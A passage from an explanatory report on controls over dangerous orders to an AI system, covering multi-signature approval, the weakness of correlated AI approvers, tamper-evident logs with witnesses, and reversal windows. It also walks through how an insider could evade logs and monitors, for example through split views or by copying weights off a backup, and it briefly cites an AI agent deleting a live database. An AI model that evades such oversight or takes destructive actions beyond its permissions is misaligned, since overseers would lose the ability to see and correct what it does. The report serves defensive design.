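| Change the logging, the key holders or the number who must agree | Every other limit may fall | Usually little | At least 3 of 5 |

If any key holder can halt the system, the probability of paralysis is only 0.00001, but the probability of misuse is 0.41, so the company should expect an unnecessary halt sooner or later. That is acceptable if a halt pauses the system and preserves its weights and records. Deleting the model can't be undone, so it needs several signatures. If a hospital or a power company depends on the system, even a pause could hurt people, so a halt should switch to a simpler backup service.

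The person who halts the system cannot restart it alone, so nobody can run it on new terms just by halting it. But one key holder could obstruct the others by halting the system again after every restart. The company can deal with this by letting any three key holders suspend one person's right to halt for a few days.

One signature should be enough for an order only if it reduces what the AI system can do and leaves the records and controls intact. An order's wording is a poor guide to whether it meets this test. "Stop the logging" and "disable the monitor" both sound like halting something, but they leave the system just as capable and make its use harder to see. One person should be able to restore safeguards only to a version that three key holders approved earlier. Otherwise, an attacker could "restore" an old version with a known weakness.

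Changing the rules should require at least as many signatures as any other dangerous order. If two of the five key holders could lower the required number from three to one, they could in effect approve anything. Some companies may prefer to require four signatures for rule changes. The higher risk of paralysis (0.081) is easier to accept when waiting a week does little harm, but two key holders could then block the repair of a faulty control.

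The stricter rules apply to the company head's order both because it would remove safeguards and because it would switch off the logging. Delaying the order is inconvenient because a customer is waiting, but the order is not urgent in the way that stopping a harmful system is.

### How the United States orders a nuclear strike

American nuclear forces do almost the opposite, with one person deciding on the most dangerous act and several people carrying it out. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces to a National Security Council decision of 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

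In Knight-Boyle's account, the president then uses a code on a plastic card to prove his identity to a command centre, which broadcasts an encrypted order containing the codes for unlocking the weapons. In each underground launch centre, two officers check the order's authentication codes against a card from a locked safe and turn their launch keys at the same time. Five crews of two control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

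The two-person rule stops a rogue officer from launching nuclear weapons alone. It is not meant to restrain the president, and the crews couldn't sensibly do so, because they can tell whether his order is authentic but know almost nothing about why he gave it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war* draws the same distinction between past reforms, which aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, and current proposals, which aim to prevent an unwise first strike. An AI company that has two engineers carry out its head's orders could mistakenly count them as a check on him.

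Some officials have tried to restrain presidents informally. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, asked officials to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that their subordinates had no obligation to comply, and that Schlesinger and Milley might not have been able to stop the order.

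Former officials interviewed by Knight-Boyle are more confident in the safeguards against an unprovoked strike order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US Strategic Command, said officers would ask why the president wanted a strike and would have to refuse an illegal one. Greg Weaver worried more about an erratic president during a war, when an order is easier to justify and there may be less time for questions.

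Speed is the main argument for giving the US president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide on a response. The Congressional Research Service quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." The argument is much weaker when no attack is under way, and several bills in Congress specifically concern first use. Removing an AI system's safeguards is like a first strike in that there is time to ask other people.

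### Emergency access

Many organisations keep an emergency route into their computer systems, called "break-glass" access. For an AI system, this could mean letting two key holders act when a third cannot be found. The company will need this less often if any one key holder can halt the system, since a halt gives the others time to assemble. Emergency access is still useful when a halt would be dangerous, for example if the system routes ambulances and a fault needs repair at night.

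The emergency rule could end up replacing the ordinary one. A 2-of-5 rule has a misuse probability of 0.081, more than nine times that of 3-of-5. If the company head is one of the two signers, he needs only one corrupt colleague among the other four, and the probability of there being at least one is 0.34. He could describe the waiting customer as an emergency, or create one by scheduling the order for a night when three key holders are travelling. Any rule that requires fewer signatures when people don't answer gives a dishonest person a reason to make them unreachable.

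Temporary access also tends to become permanent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covered 21 software systems that let AI agents act on a user's behalf. In 16 of them, users set the scope of an agent's permissions, and the paper describes a related drift in which that scope only expands. It cites the deletion of a live database at the software company Replit in July 2025 as an example of the harm accumulated permissions can do.

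The company should therefore limit what two people can do, however serious they say the situation is. They might be allowed to install a repair that three key holders have already approved, or restart the system with fewer permissions. They should not be able to remove safeguards, switch off logging or change the rules. Each emergency order should notify all five key holders at once and expire after, say, 24 hours, and the same two people should not be able to renew it. The enforcement point has to apply these limits itself, because two people abusing the emergency route would ignore them. The route can also bypass a waiting period, so every action it permits must be safe to take without one.

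### AI systems as approvers

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions. An AI approver would cost little, would always be available when a human key holder is hard to reach, and could read every line of a long order. But requiring several approvers works, they say, when the reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. AI agents trained on similar data probably have the same blind spots, and the same malicious text may deceive all of them. Gekker and colleagues instead recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof of a system's properties.

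Their agenda is based on interviews with experts and a workshop, but several experiments support the claim about shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

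Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. They used ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their result. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including models from different companies. Choosing a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found the two types tended to make the same errors, though it tested only two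 scoring models.

These experiments measured honest errors in grading and answering questions. Deliberate attacks could be worse, since a text that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive the other copies. Giving separate keys to five copies of one model therefore adds little more protection than having a single key holder. If the company head can retrain the approving model or edit its instructions, he also controls its vote. Its approval would be independent of him only if an outside organisation ran the model.

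Human approvers have a different weakness in that they tire. Gekker and colleagues expect people who must approve many actions by AI agents to start approving them automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads each of five requests carefully with one who reaches the three-hundredth routine request and clicks "approve" on a harmful one. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but hospital observations are consistent with them. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no need to repeat the whole check of a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

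Key holders should therefore see few requests. Decisions about removing safeguards may come up only a few times a year, which leaves time to read each one, but if key holders also had to approve hundreds of routine orders, the company head could hide such a decision among them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* proposes approving low-risk actions automatically and asking people only about dangerous ones. An AI system could help sort the requests and warn key holders when an order has no end date or gives access to only one account. Its approval should not count as one of the three signatures, because a mistaken signature would reduce the number of people the company head needs, while a false alarm would only take up some of the key holders' time.

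## Logs that cannot be rewritten unseen

Key holders can refuse only the orders they see. To find out whether the company head bypassed them or used an approved order for another purpose, they need a record of every order the enforcement point received, who signed it and what happened next. The company head has a reason to change that record, and the people who maintain it usually work for him.

In the simplest kind of log, the system adds a line to a text file for each event. An administrator can delete the line about the safeguards, and no later reader will know it was there. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared this with stronger designs. They generated a log of 10,000 actions by a simulated AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with software tools), then edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten places. Their checking program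 caught none of the changes to the plain log, because it had nothing to check the entries against.

### Chaining the entries

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Whenever the system adds an entry, it hashes the new entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone edits entry 1, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃. Anyone with the file can recompute the hashes and find the first one that doesn't match. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who linked hashes this way to time-stamp documents.

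In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, a hash chain exposed every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The company head's order is the last entry when he would most like to remove it, so the chain alone would not expose its removal.

He could also delete entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, points out that a valid chain stays valid when its last entries are removed. A shortened log therefore looks like one that never had more entries. A reader can detect this only by getting the latest hash and the number of entries from another source.

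The company head could also edit an old entry and recompute every hash after it. A keyed hash makes that harder because nobody can compute it without a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested ten-entry logs that used a keyed hash, and the checking program caught all 500 attempts to alter them. But the attacker in those trials did not have the key, and the company head could probably get it from whoever runs the server.

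Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey dealt with part of this problem in 1999. In their scheme, the logging machine hashes its key after each entry to make the next key, then erases the old one. Someone who takes over the machine on Tuesday finds Tuesday's key but can't work backwards from it to forge Monday's entries. A trusted outsider keeps the first key to check the log later. The intruder can still write false entries from Tuesday onwards. A company head whose engineers set up the machine could also have copied the first key before anyone used it.

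### From a chain to a tree

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, a reader has to recompute every hash in between. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 that a log built as a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, needs far less work. For a log with eight entries, A to H, the system hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

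```
              ABCDEFGH
         ABCD          EFGH
       AB    CD      EF    GH
      A  B  C  D    E  F  G  H
```

The company then signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries and the root.

Suppose a reader has the checkpoint and the text of entry F, and wants proof that F is in the log. The company sends her the hashes E, GH and ABCD. She hashes F and combines the result with E to get EF, then with GH to get EFGH, and finally with ABCD to get the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, F is in the log. This proof has three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. With 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

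The tree also makes it easy to prove that nobody has changed old entries. If the reader saved the root ABCD when the log had four entries, the company only needs to send her EFGH. She combines the two and compares the result with the new root. A match means the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. This proof takes one hash because the old log is the left half of the new tree. If she had saved her checkpoint at three entries, she would need four hashes (C, D, AB and EFGH), since three entries end in the middle of a pair.

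Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a logging program for AI agents on personal computers that puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them together. Otherwise, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of hashes is odd, some systems pair the last one with itself, which gives a log of A, B, C the same root as a log of A, B, C, C. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, avoids this ambiguity by signing the number of entries along with the root.

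None of this takes much time or storage. Zhang's program took about 1.3 milliseconds to process and log a typical action, and handled about 400 actions a second. In a log of 10,000 actions, a proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing the proof took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every hash in the log, a flaw that also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 0.05 milliseconds per event and stored 512 bytes for each, compared with 272 for a plain log.

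Merkle trees are best known from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. A certificate authority could issue a false certificate for a bank, by mistake or after a break-in, and the bank might never find out. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling wrote *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), an experimental specification that replaced the first one, RFC 6962, from 2013. They intend the logs to let anyone notice suspect certificates, and hope that browsers will eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log them all. An AI system's enforcement point could apply the same rule and refuse any order without proof that it is in the log.

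### When the owner rewrites the log

So far, the reader has relied on a checkpoint that the company signed, but the company head can have another one signed. His staff could delete entry F, recompute the tree and sign the new root. Every remaining entry would then have a valid proof, and a reader who had never seen the old checkpoint could not tell that anything was missing. Zhang and Beshane both say their systems do not protect against an owner with this much access. Seyedkazemi Ardebili similarly admits that whoever holds the signing key in his system can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

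The company head can hide his order to remove the safeguards without deleting anything. He keeps two versions of the log, one with the order for the engineers who work with the model and one without it for the board's auditor. This is called a split view. Each version grows normally and passes every check run on it alone. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked logs, their program caught none of them by checking one log at a time, but caught all ten by comparing the logs with roots stored outside the system.

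Witnesses make this comparison routine. The company sends each new checkpoint to every witness, with a proof that the new log extends the one the witness last approved. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the checkpoint and saves it. Otherwise, it refuses. Readers ignore checkpoints that lack enough countersignatures. A witness stores only a few hundred bytes and never sees the entries, so a university, an audit firm or even a competitor could do the job without learning much about the company.

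Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three countersignatures. This is much weaker than the similar 3-of-5 rule for key holders, because a single dishonest witness can defeat it. The company head could show one version of the log to witnesses 1 and 2 and another to witnesses 3 and 4. If witness 5 signs both, each version has three countersignatures.

In general, two conflicting checkpoints that each carry k countersignatures from a group of n witnesses must have at least

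2k − n

witnesses in common. An honest witness never signs both, so this is also the number of dishonest witnesses the company head needs. With three of five it is one, with four of five it is three, and with all five it is five. Stricter rules make outages more likely, since under 4-of-5 nobody can approve a new checkpoint while two witnesses are offline. Four of five still seems the better choice for a log of dangerous orders, which can usually wait a few hours.

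Even if all the witnesses collude, readers who saved their own checkpoints can catch the company head. Any of them can ask for proof that today's log extends the version recorded in last month's checkpoint, and he cannot provide it if he has rewritten an entry from before that checkpoint. If two readers find different roots in checkpoints of the same size, they can show both to anyone as evidence, because the company signed them. To keep a split view secret, he would have to prevent the readers of each version from ever comparing checkpoints.

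A company can also store its checkpoints with a time-stamping service or on a public blockchain, where nobody can easily withdraw them. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from trials on a test network that storing one root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network that runs on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent acts once a second, up to the last 100 seconds of entries have no outside protection. Cutting this to ten seconds raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is justified mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on somebody to trust. A company and its board can choose witnesses together, so they probably don't need a public blockchain.

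A stored root proves what the log contained, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from it. If the company head destroys the log, the witnesses can prove that it had 4,812 entries but cannot produce any of them, so somebody outside the company needs to keep full copies.

### Missing entries and false ones

A log that nobody has altered can still omit an important act. Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

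Zhao and colleagues also prove that better cryptography cannot reveal an action that an agent left out of its log. If an agent logs three approved emails, its log is the same whether or not it also sent a fourth, unapproved email without logging it. Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so a reader who concludes that a person approved every email is wrong if the fourth was sent. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because an unrecorded email doesn't change any of them.

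The proof implies that the key holders need only one reliable entry to show that someone removed the safeguards in March. To show that nobody did, they need a record that would have included any removal and that comes from a source the company head does not control.

The problem also occurs in real software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent, pass its requests to software tools and record what happened. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit a reply from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified all 28 records. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. When the model made several tool calls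 at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness, at the points where the harness communicated with the model and the computer. Comparing the two records in both directions shows what the harness left out and what it made up. In a test whose rules they fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, though the tasks were short programming jobs and nobody was trying to corrupt both the harness and the second recorder.

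The AI company could get a second record from whoever runs the storage that holds the model's weights. If the storage provider counts five reads of the weights in a week and the company's log lists only four, the fifth needs explaining. Numbering the entries also helps. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with many agents, observers number every event on each channel they watch, so a dropped entry leaves a gap. They can't number events on a channel that nobody watches.

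Logging every action is easier when all actions have to go through one place. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a program that sits between AI agents and the tools they use. A manager signs a mandate that lists which tools an agent may use, with what limits and for how long. The program checks every request against the mandate, and the tools accept connections only from the program, so an agent cannot bypass it. Racioppi is still building the system and has published targets but no measurements. One target is that the log should contain every request even when parts of the system fail. He concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next outside time stamp.

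Mandato logs both refusals and approvals, whereas Zhang's program logs only approvals. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent made 20 requests, five of them forbidden, and the log contained only the other 15. Zhang limits repeated attempts by deducting requests from a fixed budget, which may be enough for an agent on a home computer. Omitting refusals would be a mistake in a log meant to restrain a company head. If his order to remove the safeguards failed with only two signatures, the other three key holders would want to know before he tried again.

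A log also does not establish that its entries are true. Zhang's program records what an agent claims to have done without checking whether it did. Similarly, the company head could sign an order for "security research" and use the model for something else. The log would preserve his false reason, which may still be useful later if somebody compares it with what he did.

### Writing the entry before carrying out the order

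If the enforcement point acts before it writes the log entry, a crash between the two steps leaves the change unrecorded. It should therefore log the order, act on it and then log the result. After a crash, an investigator can look for any order that has no logged result.

An entry described as "logged" may not yet be on disk. A program usually hands its data to the operating system, which may hold them in memory before writing them to disk, and if the power fails in that interval, the entry is lost. Beshane built a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and gives each caller a signed receipt stating whether the entry had reached the disk. With four tasks running at once, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it did not wait for the disk. When it waited, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds.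 Running more tasks at once did not help, because each had to wait its turn to keep the entries in order.

A delay of 16 milliseconds doesn't matter for orders about safeguards, which come up a few times a year. It could matter for a log of every conversation with a popular model, so the company might write those entries to disk in batches and accept that a crash could lose the last second of them.

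The company owns the disk, though, and Beshane's receipts don't protect against an administrator who replaces the whole log with an older copy. For a dangerous order, the enforcement point should wait until enough witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint that includes the entry and an outside reader has confirmed receiving the full text. The wait would probably last seconds, and it closes the gap Racioppi concedes, because no such order takes effect while its entry is still easy to suppress.

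Certificate Transparency logs issue a signed timestamp for each entry. According to the IETF's 2021 draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. Failure to provide that proof is evidence against the log. If each key holder received such a timestamp when signing an order, the company head could not later remove the entry unnoticed.

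Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests if it cannot write to the log, since carrying on would leave a gap in the numbering. The company's enforcement point should do the same for most orders, but not for an emergency halt. If a halt required a working log, anyone who could break the log could prevent the key holders from stopping the system. A halt should take effect at once and go into the log as soon as the log works again.

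### Alarms and outside readers

A log that stops growing may mean that nothing is happening, or that somebody has switched it off. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, asks that records distinguish a missing entry from an event that never took place. The company can do this by adding an empty entry every minute and having the witnesses raise an alarm if no new checkpoint arrives for, say, five minutes. The alarm has to go directly to the key holders and the board, because a message to the company's own security desk might be stopped there. Regular empty entries only prove that the logging program is running, so the company head could keep them coming while his own activity bypassed the log.

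The witnesses check that entries are only ever added to the log, so someone else has to read them. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that careful reading is a poor way to find alterations. One AI model flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 per cent and 42 per cent. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37 per cent of altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of unaltered ones. Readers should leave detecting alterations to the hashes and the second record, and concentrate on whether the orders were acceptable.

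Fixed fields make a log easier to review. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a harmful action in a simulated log and searched for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. They wrote both the incident and the searches themselves, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Still, a reader who can list every order that removed a safeguard, with its end date and the account it benefited, is more likely to notice that one account keeps appearing.

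The company could log its orders separately from its users' conversations. With only a few dozen orders a year, an outside reader could study each one, and the orders contain little private information apart from the signers' names. How long that reader has to respond depends on the delay before an order takes effect.

### Keeping private data out of a permanent record

Conversation logs are harder to open to outsiders because they contain what people told the model, and some of those people will later ask the company to delete it. Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. Replacing private text with its hash, as Mandato does for sensitive values, keeps the text out of the log, but Beshane warns that this does not hide short or predictable data. Anyone can hash every possible date of birth and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this, as long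 as the company keeps the number secret.

Another solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key and build the tree from the encrypted text. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand then gets three keys, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system. To delete an entry, the company destroys that entry's key. The encrypted text stays in place, so all the proofs still work, but nobody can read the entry. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the company must also destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because the program can recompute each entry's key from it. Zhang suggests the same method of deletion but has not built it.

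Deletion of this kind also lets the company head destroy evidence without breaking any hashes. If he controls the keys, he can make his own conversations with the unrestricted model unreadable and call this a privacy request. Destroying a key should require its own log entry, and several key holders should have to approve it if the conversation involved a model without safeguards. Orders should stay readable. When the company discards old entries, Tallam advises it either to keep the roots and proofs for them or to state openly the date before which nobody can check the log.

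### The order to stop logging

Suppose the company head persuades two other key holders to sign two orders with him. The first, logged as entry 4,811, removes the safeguards for his account, and the second, entry 4,812, switches off the logging. The enforcement point stops the log only after four witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint of size 4,812 and the outside reader has received the text. The last entry is therefore the order to stop logging, signed by all three, and the alarm goes off five minutes later.

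The board now knows who turned off logging and when, but not what the company head is doing with the model, which the log will never record.

He can try to remove the evidence from the log. If he cuts the log back to 4,810 entries, the witnesses still have a checkpoint of size 4,812. If he replaces the last entry with a routine update, he cannot prove that the new log extends any checkpoint that included the original. Instead of giving the order, he might have an engineer kill the logging program. There would be no entry 4,812, but the regular empty entries would also stop, which would set off the alarm. The enforcement point would also reject all further orders except a halt, since none could come with proof that it was in the log.

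The person whose authority is being limited could best evade these controls by leaving the log alone. An engineer who is used to doing what he asks could copy the weights from a backup disk to another machine, remove the safeguards there and give him the password. The company's log would keep growing, the witnesses would keep signing it, and every proof would still be valid. The key holders would learn of the copy only if somebody outside his control kept a record of who read the backup disk.

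## Delays and time-limited reversal

A log entry helps the key holders only if they can still act on it. A reversal window gives them time to do so. Either the order waits before it takes effect, or it takes effect at once and people can undo it until a deadline.

### How each form works

Suppose the company uses a 72-hour wait, and the third key holder signs the order to remove the safeguards at nine on Monday morning. The enforcement point then takes these steps:

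1. It announces the order, with its full text and the time it will take effect, nine on Thursday.
2. It writes the announcement to the log and waits for the witnesses to countersign.
3. It notifies all five key holders, the board and the outside reader.
4. It accepts signed objections until Thursday.
5. If enough people object, it cancels the order and logs the cancellation.
6. If too few object, it removes the safeguards at nine on Thursday and logs that the order is final.

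Cancelling a delayed change takes little work because nothing in the AI system has changed yet. With time-limited reversal, the enforcement point saves the old version where the company head's staff cannot reach it, then makes the change on Monday. Notices and objections work as they do with a delay, but if an objection succeeds, the enforcement point reloads the old version and logs the restoration. Otherwise, the change becomes final on Thursday, and the company may discard the old version.

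Under both a delay and a time-limited reversal, silence counts as consent, so neither works if nobody reads the notice. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, studied attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage funds and software on a blockchain by voting, usually with one vote per token. The 26 DAOs they examined warned members of dangerous proposals through X, Telegram and Discord, and had no more reliable way to reach them all. An AI company with five key holders can set each holder's device to confirm receipt of a notice, and staff can telephone anyone whose device does not.

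### Why the right to undo has to end

A permanent power to undo orders is a second root authority, even without the power to write new ones. If the company's head could undo any past order at any time, he could reverse the ones that added the safeguards, restricted his own account and appointed the key holders. The system would then return to the state in which he alone controlled it.

Giving somebody else the power to reverse orders at any time would only change who holds it. That person could threaten to reverse one order unless the key holders approved another. Customers could not rely on any permission, because it might be revoked years after the company granted it. Once the reversal window closes, reversing an order should require a new order with its own signatures and window.

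A reversal window should allow only the order it covers to be reversed. Suppose three key holders change the system's instructions on Monday and change them again on Tuesday. Reversing Monday's change by restoring Sunday's text would also erase Tuesday's change, to which nobody objected. The enforcement point should refuse to do this unless it has first undone Tuesday's change in response to separate objections.

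### Which acts must wait

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control program for AI agents that handle insurance claims, loans and payments. The program labels each act in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A compensable act, such as a payment to the wrong person, is one that someone can make amends for afterwards. The program may let a doubtful act go ahead under observation if it is reversible, but it sends an equally doubtful irreversible act to a human reviewer. An engineer maintains the labels, so the agent cannot relabel its own acts. The company head should not control the labels either.

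Acts on an AI system could be sorted like this:

| Act | What people can restore | What they cannot recall | Form of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions of a chatbot with no tools | The old text | Answers it has already given | Undo |
| Narrow permissions | The old permissions | Work lost in the meantime | Undo |
| Replace the weights | The old weights, from a protected copy | Whatever the new model did | Wait, unless reviewers have tested the new weights |
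| Widen permissions | The old permissions | Messages sent and files copied | Wait |
| Remove safeguards | The safeguards | Copies of the unrestricted model, and harm done with it | Wait |
| Switch off the logging | The logging program | Entries that nobody recorded | Wait |
| Delete the weights | Nothing, without a protected copy | The model | Wait |
| Release the weights to an outsider | Nothing | The outsider's copy | Wait |

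An engineer can switch removed safeguards back on in a minute, but a one-terabyte file of weights takes only about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A right to undo the removal for 72 hours would therefore protect almost nothing. Whether an order is labelled reversible should depend on the worst harm someone could do before it is reversed. An order must wait if that harm would be permanent, or if the order would disable the means of noticing it. Both halves of the company head's order must wait under this rule.

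The same kind of change can need a delay in one system but not in another. New instructions for a chatbot that only answers questions can take effect at once, but new instructions for an agent that sends emails or moves money should wait, because nobody can take back what it sends.

Delaying outgoing transfers can make some otherwise irreversible acts cancellable. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientists Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer to hold outgoing blockchain transactions for a period such as 24 hours and automatically reverse any that break fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount transferred. An AI company could similarly hold large files for a day before they leave its network. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such rules are hard to get right. A hold on network transfers also would not stop an engineer from carrying out a backup disk.

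### Why a reversal is a new entry

Cancelling an order returns the system to its earlier state, but deleting the order and its cancellation from the log would hide what the company head attempted and could make an old approval valid again.

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one of $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their control program marks the approval as stale and holds the payment. If someone then changes the estimate back to $4,800, the approval stays stale because the log still contains the change, and the agent needs a new decision.

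Suppose three key holders approve the removal of the safeguards on Monday and others cancel it on Wednesday. On Friday the company head's engineers reset the order's status to "approved". An enforcement point that checked only the current status and the signatures would carry out the order, because the three signatures are still valid. If it also read the log, it would find the cancellation after those signatures and require new ones.

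The order of entries also determines what happens at the deadline. If a cancellation arrives one second before nine on Thursday, the enforcement point might already have checked for objections but not yet acted. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require the final check and the action to be a single step, so that no new entry can be added between them.

They tested their rules on 42 invented cases. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated an approval. A simpler program that never rechecked approvals acted on all 15, while their program stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, whose effect had already begun. They acknowledge that they wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison that could not succeed, so the result shows that the rules behave as designed but not how much they would help a real company. The extra checks also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, up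 from five.

### How long the window must be

A window works only if people recognise a bad order, gather enough objectors and complete the reversal before it closes:

detection time + convening time + reversal time < length of the window

Cancelling a waiting order takes seconds, so the reversal time matters mainly when somebody has to reload a model. Suppose it takes 12 hours to convene the objectors, and detection takes 24 hours on average. A simple model of detection is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of noticing the problem in the next hour stays the same however long it has gone unnoticed. The share of bad orders that people catch in time is then

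1 − e^(−(window − convening time) ÷ average detection time)

A 72-hour window leaves 60 hours for detection once 12 hours are set aside for convening. If detection takes 24 hours on average, the share detected in time is 1 − e^(−60/24), or 92 per cent. A 24-hour window leaves only 12 hours for detection, and the share falls to 39 per cent. The next table keeps the 12 hours for convening and varies the average detection time.

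| Window | Detection averages 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 63% | 39% | 15% |
| 48 hours | 95% | 78% | 39% |
| 72 hours | 99.3% | 92% | 57% |
| 7 days | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 89% |

Quicker detection can replace a longer wait. A 48-hour window with an average detection time of 12 hours works better than a 72-hour window with an average of 24. A company that wants a shorter window should therefore first pay for outside readers and reliable notices.

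The exponential model can overstate the chance of detection during the delay because it assumes a constant rate, while people are less likely to notice something at night and over holidays. A company head who knows this can have the last signature added on the evening before a long weekend. Counting only working days toward the delay would remove that advantage. The enforcement point also needs a clock that the company head's staff cannot set forward.

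### Windows already in use

Cloud companies impose some of the most familiar waiting periods. They store encryption keys for their customers, and deleting a key makes the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore waits at least a week before deleting a key from its Key Management Service. Its separate service for payment keys has its own limits. Google Cloud's *Key version states* and Microsoft's guide to Azure Key Vault list the limits for those companies' services.

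| Service | Shortest window | Default | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| AWS Payment Cryptography | 3 days | 7 days | 180 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 24 hours for most keys | 30 days | 120 days |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |

These services combine the two forms of window. At AWS, a key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but AWS destroys it only after the waiting period. If a forgotten program still needs the key, the program fails while the customer can still cancel the deletion. The customer can also set an alarm for attempts to use the key during this period. AWS logs both the scheduling and the eventual deletion. According to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, a key is disabled after its deletion is cancelled, so someone has to enable it separately.

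An AI company could delete a model the same way, taking it offline at once and destroying the weights a month later. The wait has to be long enough for someone who needs the model to notice it is gone. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key before scheduling its destruction, and keeping it disabled for a full cycle of whatever uses it. For a process that runs every quarter, that could mean three months. An organisation can require that keys be disabled before they are scheduled for destruction, according to Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction*.

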